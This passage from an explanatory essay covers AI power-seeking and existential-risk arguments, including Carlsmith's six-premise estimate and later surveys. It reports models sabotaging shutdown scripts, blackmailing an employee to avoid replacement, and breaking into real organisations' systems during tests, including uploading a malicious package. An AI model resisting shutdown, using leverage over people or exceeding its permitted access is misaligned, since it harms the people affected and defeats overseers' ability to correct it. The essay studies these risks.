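The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. How easily a system could have ended up with different values depends on its training, which the theorem does not account for.

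The second and third objections are convincing against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It could serve as one only if the random rearrangements resembled what training produces. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a system can avoid shutdown without any special desire to survive, which corrects the idea that only a system with a human fear of death would resist.

### Replies that don't need random goals

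Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took a step in that direction in 2023. They considered only the goals that fit an agent's training, and argued that an agent that learns one of these is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of Thorstad's third objection, because developers can't use training to choose between goals that fit it equally well. But the result is still mathematical and assumes that the agent learns a goal. If training on human writing makes some of those goals much more likely than others, the general tendency to avoid shutdown may not apply.

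Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes no assumption about how likely different goals are. If an agent needs time to achieve its goal and people could stop it at any point, the risk of being stopped lowers how much it can expect to achieve. With a 10% chance that people will intervene and leave it with nothing, the agent can expect only 90% of what it would otherwise achieve. Reducing that chance to 1% would raise this to 99%, so the reduction is worth up to nine percentage points to the agent, whether its goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems.

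Clark accepts that the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do, because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. The agent might lose more than it gains by reducing the chance of being stopped. It could also reduce that chance without attacking anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people who could stop it. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that values correction and thinks it may be wrong about its goal, or to one whose goal requires people to stay in charge.

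Tarsney replies to the sceptics that the exact probabilities hardly matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He is right if the chance is 50%, but his results establish that figure only for random goals, which he doesn't claim real systems have. Instrumental reasoning supports the conditional forecast that a system is likely to seize power if it strongly wants something that power would bring, cares little about the harm, and expects to succeed. Gallow and Thorstad are right that nobody can derive a catastrophe from that reasoning alone.

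### Refusing to shut down

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested some of this on existing models. It gave them a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were the problem, because they required the model both to finish the maths and to let the computer shut down. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took priority even if some problems remained, the models they tested complied every time. Palisade later tested more models, and some resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs in certain versions of the test. The rate depended heavily on the wording. Oddly, models were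 less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user.

A strong wish to survive should not disappear when someone clarifies the order of priorities, so in most of these cases the model seems to have been trying to complete its task and confused about which instruction mattered more. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that disables its off switch to finish some math problems is doing roughly what Bostrom predicted without assuming that it would value survival for its own sake.

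### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies the chance to blackmail Kyle over his affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat to the AI and the conflict between its goal and the company's plans, the models behaved properly.

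The setting was very artificial, since the AI had hardly any other way to save itself and the news of the affair was among the few emails it read. In the 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. They think researchers in both fields have relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and been too quick to attribute human motives to their subjects.

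Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognized the scenario as fictional. It doesn't show what would happen in a real company, since the model might be wrong about its own reasons.

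Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to instrumental power-seeking. The model identifies a threat to its goal, finds leverage over the person responsible, and uses it. But it uses that leverage to try to change one man's mind, which is far from seeking control of humanity. The 96% rate also comes from a situation that researchers designed to elicit this behavior.

### Break-ins during tests

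In 2026 models did real damage in situations that nobody had designed to tempt them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September the company added a fourth case and a much longer analysis. All four happened in the same outside partner's exercises, in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

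Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An unreleased research model wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, but stopped its attack once it realised its mistake. It may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns from earlier points in the record.

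The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

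In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that assessment and said it should not have relied so much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. A search that started from about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as bad.

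These findings point to obedience to a task and very poor judgement. They also include a small example of instrumental convergence. While trying to reach the data, Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for something it needed, although nobody had given it a goal involving money. By Thorstad's distinction this is Goal Pursuit, but far from the catastrophic kind, because the model looked for only as much money as the task seemed to require.

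In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so in a real situation. The improvement suggests that more capable models needn't be more reckless. Anthropic has some evidence that changes in training helped, but it found no single cause of the original problem.

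A separate case at AISI is harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off, and the unsanctioned activity as sustained. The Record reports that AISI thought its own design had partly enabled the behaviour but also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". The finding that models concealed nothing therefore covers only the other four cases.

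A test for power-seeking would have to separate what a model acquires to do its task from what it acquires beyond that. Researchers could give a model an easy job, such as correcting the spelling in a report, and leave an administrator's password where the model will find it. Even a reckless model would not need the password to fix the spelling. If a model copied the password anyway and kept it for later, trying to complete the task would be a poor explanation.

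## Combining the steps into one estimate

Someone with a view on each step of the argument can combine those views into a single probability of disaster. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | Main reason for doubt |
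|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | Progress may take longer |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Narrower systems may do most of the work |
| 3. Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
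| 4. Some of the dangerous versions seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may have prompted people to act |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain it |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems may create a good future |

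Carlsmith rounds the total to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. His argument doesn't require superintelligence or a single system with a decisive strategic advantage, because premise 5 is about what all the systems do together.

### Assuming the earlier premises

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. For three premises, the rule is

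$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of B if A is true. So Carlsmith didn't think there was a 40% chance that AI would disempower humanity. He thought there was a 40% chance of this in a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

People who forget these conditions can get a figure that is far too low. Suppose a disaster requires three failures: testers miss a system's bad values, the system escapes their control, and nobody stops it afterwards. There is a 20% chance that the system is far more capable than the people watching it, and then each failure has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 5% chance. Across both cases, the chance of any one failure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. Treating the failures as independent gives

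$$0.22^3 \approx 1.1\%$$

but the true probability is

$$0.2 \times 0.9^3 + 0.8 \times 0.05^3 \approx 14.6\%$$

If testers have missed the bad values, the system is probably far more capable than they are, so the chance of the second failure is about 75%. After two failures, the chance of the third is about 89%. Multiplying 22%, 75% and 89% gives the correct combined probability of about 15%.

If one premise is true, that can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith thinks a very damaging failure might lead to recalls, new laws or even bans, which would make premise 5 less likely.

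Another common mistake is to count one safeguard twice. Someone might lower the probability of premise 3 because testing will expose dangerous systems, then lower the probability of premise 4 for the same reason. But premise 4 assumes the dangerous systems still look attractive to use, so the second reduction needs a different reason, such as monitoring after release.

The chance that a system tries to take over and the chance that it succeeds are also linked, because the system can judge its odds before trying. If it tries only when it thinks its chance of success is above 80%, and its estimates are accurate, more than 80% of its attempts will succeed. A reckless system would try at worse odds and fail more often.

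### Premises that events have overtaken

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without saying why. A possible reason appears in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he replies to criticism from Nate Soares of MIRI. Carlsmith says he has been thinking about revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely than he assumed to end in complete disempowerment. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would bring his total to about 10%.

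Premise 1 now looks close to certain. AI has been more persuasive than elite debaters in text, broken into a hardened network and made mathematical discoveries that specialists had missed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks that AI's current abilities make recursive self-improvement plausible, and notes that companies are starting to pursue it. Premise 2 is also nearly settled, since companies are competing to build the planning systems that Carlsmith thought they might not need.

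If both premises are certain, the total becomes

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 9.9\%$$

so Carlsmith's original estimate nearly doubles even if his views about the danger stay the same. But they probably shouldn't all stay the same. He chose 40% for premise 3 partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on safety, and the systems arrived much sooner than that. On the other hand, experiments have shown that further training can greatly reduce bad behaviour in present models. Anyone updating his estimate needs to reconsider premise 3 as well.

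Premise 4 is still a forecast. Carlsmith's threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026 were far below it. They are the kind of early warning he expected, so their effect on the estimate depends largely on how companies and governments respond.

### The premises that matter most

Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total. The premises that matter most are therefore the ones people disagree about most.

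Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to review Carlsmith's premises. He reports their final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table below shows how his original total changes if he replaces one of his six figures with the superforecasters' or Soares's.

| Premise | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith's total with their figure | Soares | Carlsmith's total with his figure |
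|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 80% | 6.3% | 85% | 6.7% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 5.8% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 58% | 7.4% | 90% | 11.6% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 25% | 2.0% | 95% | 7.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5% | 0.6% | 95% | 12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 40% | 2.2% | 100% | 5.4% |

Premise 5 makes by far the biggest difference. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and more optimistic only about the last three. They mostly expected people to contain the damage, while Soares expects the first serious failure to nearly always kill everyone. He thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

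Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on premise 6 than on the others, because it is largely a question of ethics. He has moved towards their overall view, but not far. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his own estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces low probabilities whatever the subject. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, and if they give every step about 50%, six steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%. He also points out that survival can be split into steps in the same way. If humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance of survival is 22.5%.

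Carlsmith replies that some predictions do require many things to happen. His example is winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. If there were a 22.5% chance that all three held, and people had a 40% chance of surviving otherwise, their overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5%. So each side should ask whether every step in its chain is necessary.

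The same person can also make the estimate in more than one way. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the same outcome was 1%. Part of that gap may arise because the figures are medians, and the forecaster in the middle on one premise may not be in the middle on another. Carlsmith got about 5% from a three-premise version too, but he had tried to keep his answers consistent, so the agreement is a weaker check. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his numbers for the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

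These comparisons suggest that long chains push estimates down. But the effect is much too small to explain why the superforecasters say 1% and Soares says 77%.

A critic in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objects that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Much of that confidence came from a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build the relevant AI systems by then, and that chance is now close to zero.

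Carlsmith also leaves out disasters that don't involve power-seeking, such as people misusing AI. Anyone adding another route to disaster should avoid counting the same disasters twice. If the risk from power-seeking is 5% and the risk from a gradual handover of control is 3%, the total is between 5% and 8%, depending on how likely both are to happen together.

### Do vivid stories push estimates up?

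Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to be true, but can make it easier to believe. Carlsmith worries that his own account describes "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discusses it with were already concerned about AI.

To check for this, a reader who gives the story of Sable's takeover a 30% chance could write equally detailed stories in which the takeover fails. In one, Galvanic notices the stolen file, and in another, a bank traces the money. If the reader gives four incompatible stories a 30% chance each, the total is 120%, so at least one estimate is too high. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they are confident about the ending, not the steps leading to it, but then they should defend a probability for the ending without relying on the story's details.

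### Stated probabilities in 2026

In the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers, from 2023, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large figures. Each respondent gave a single number for the whole argument, so nobody can tell which premise they doubted.

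Two newer results are easy to misread:

- *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 models. They learned from what people have written about AI, so their answers add little independent evidence.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophe" by 2030. But its examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of $100 billion, a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

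In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post and two replies from colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

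Premise 3 seems to explain most of Hubinger's concern. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. But *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risks low. Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. VandeHei and Allen report hearing similar fears in private for months, which suggests the staff are sincere. The staff may still be wrong, and people already worried about AI may be more likely to work at Anthropic.

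Other individual estimates are even harder to compare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which needn't mean extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher figures for extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition rules out much of what might make premises 4 and 5 false.

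Yudkowsky and Soares are at the high end. Soares considers his own 77% too low. He differs from Carlsmith mainly on premises 3 and 5. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Carlsmith mainly about premise 5, but in the opposite direction from Soares, because they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody is close to building a superintelligence or knows how to, that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that talk of self-improvement avoids the technical details. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But Carlsmith's first premise doesn't require superintelligence, so Newport could be right about superintelligence and still have to accept the premise. To reject Carlsmith's conclusion, he would have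 to argue that systems well short of superintelligence couldn't disempower humanity, even if millions of them were running at once.
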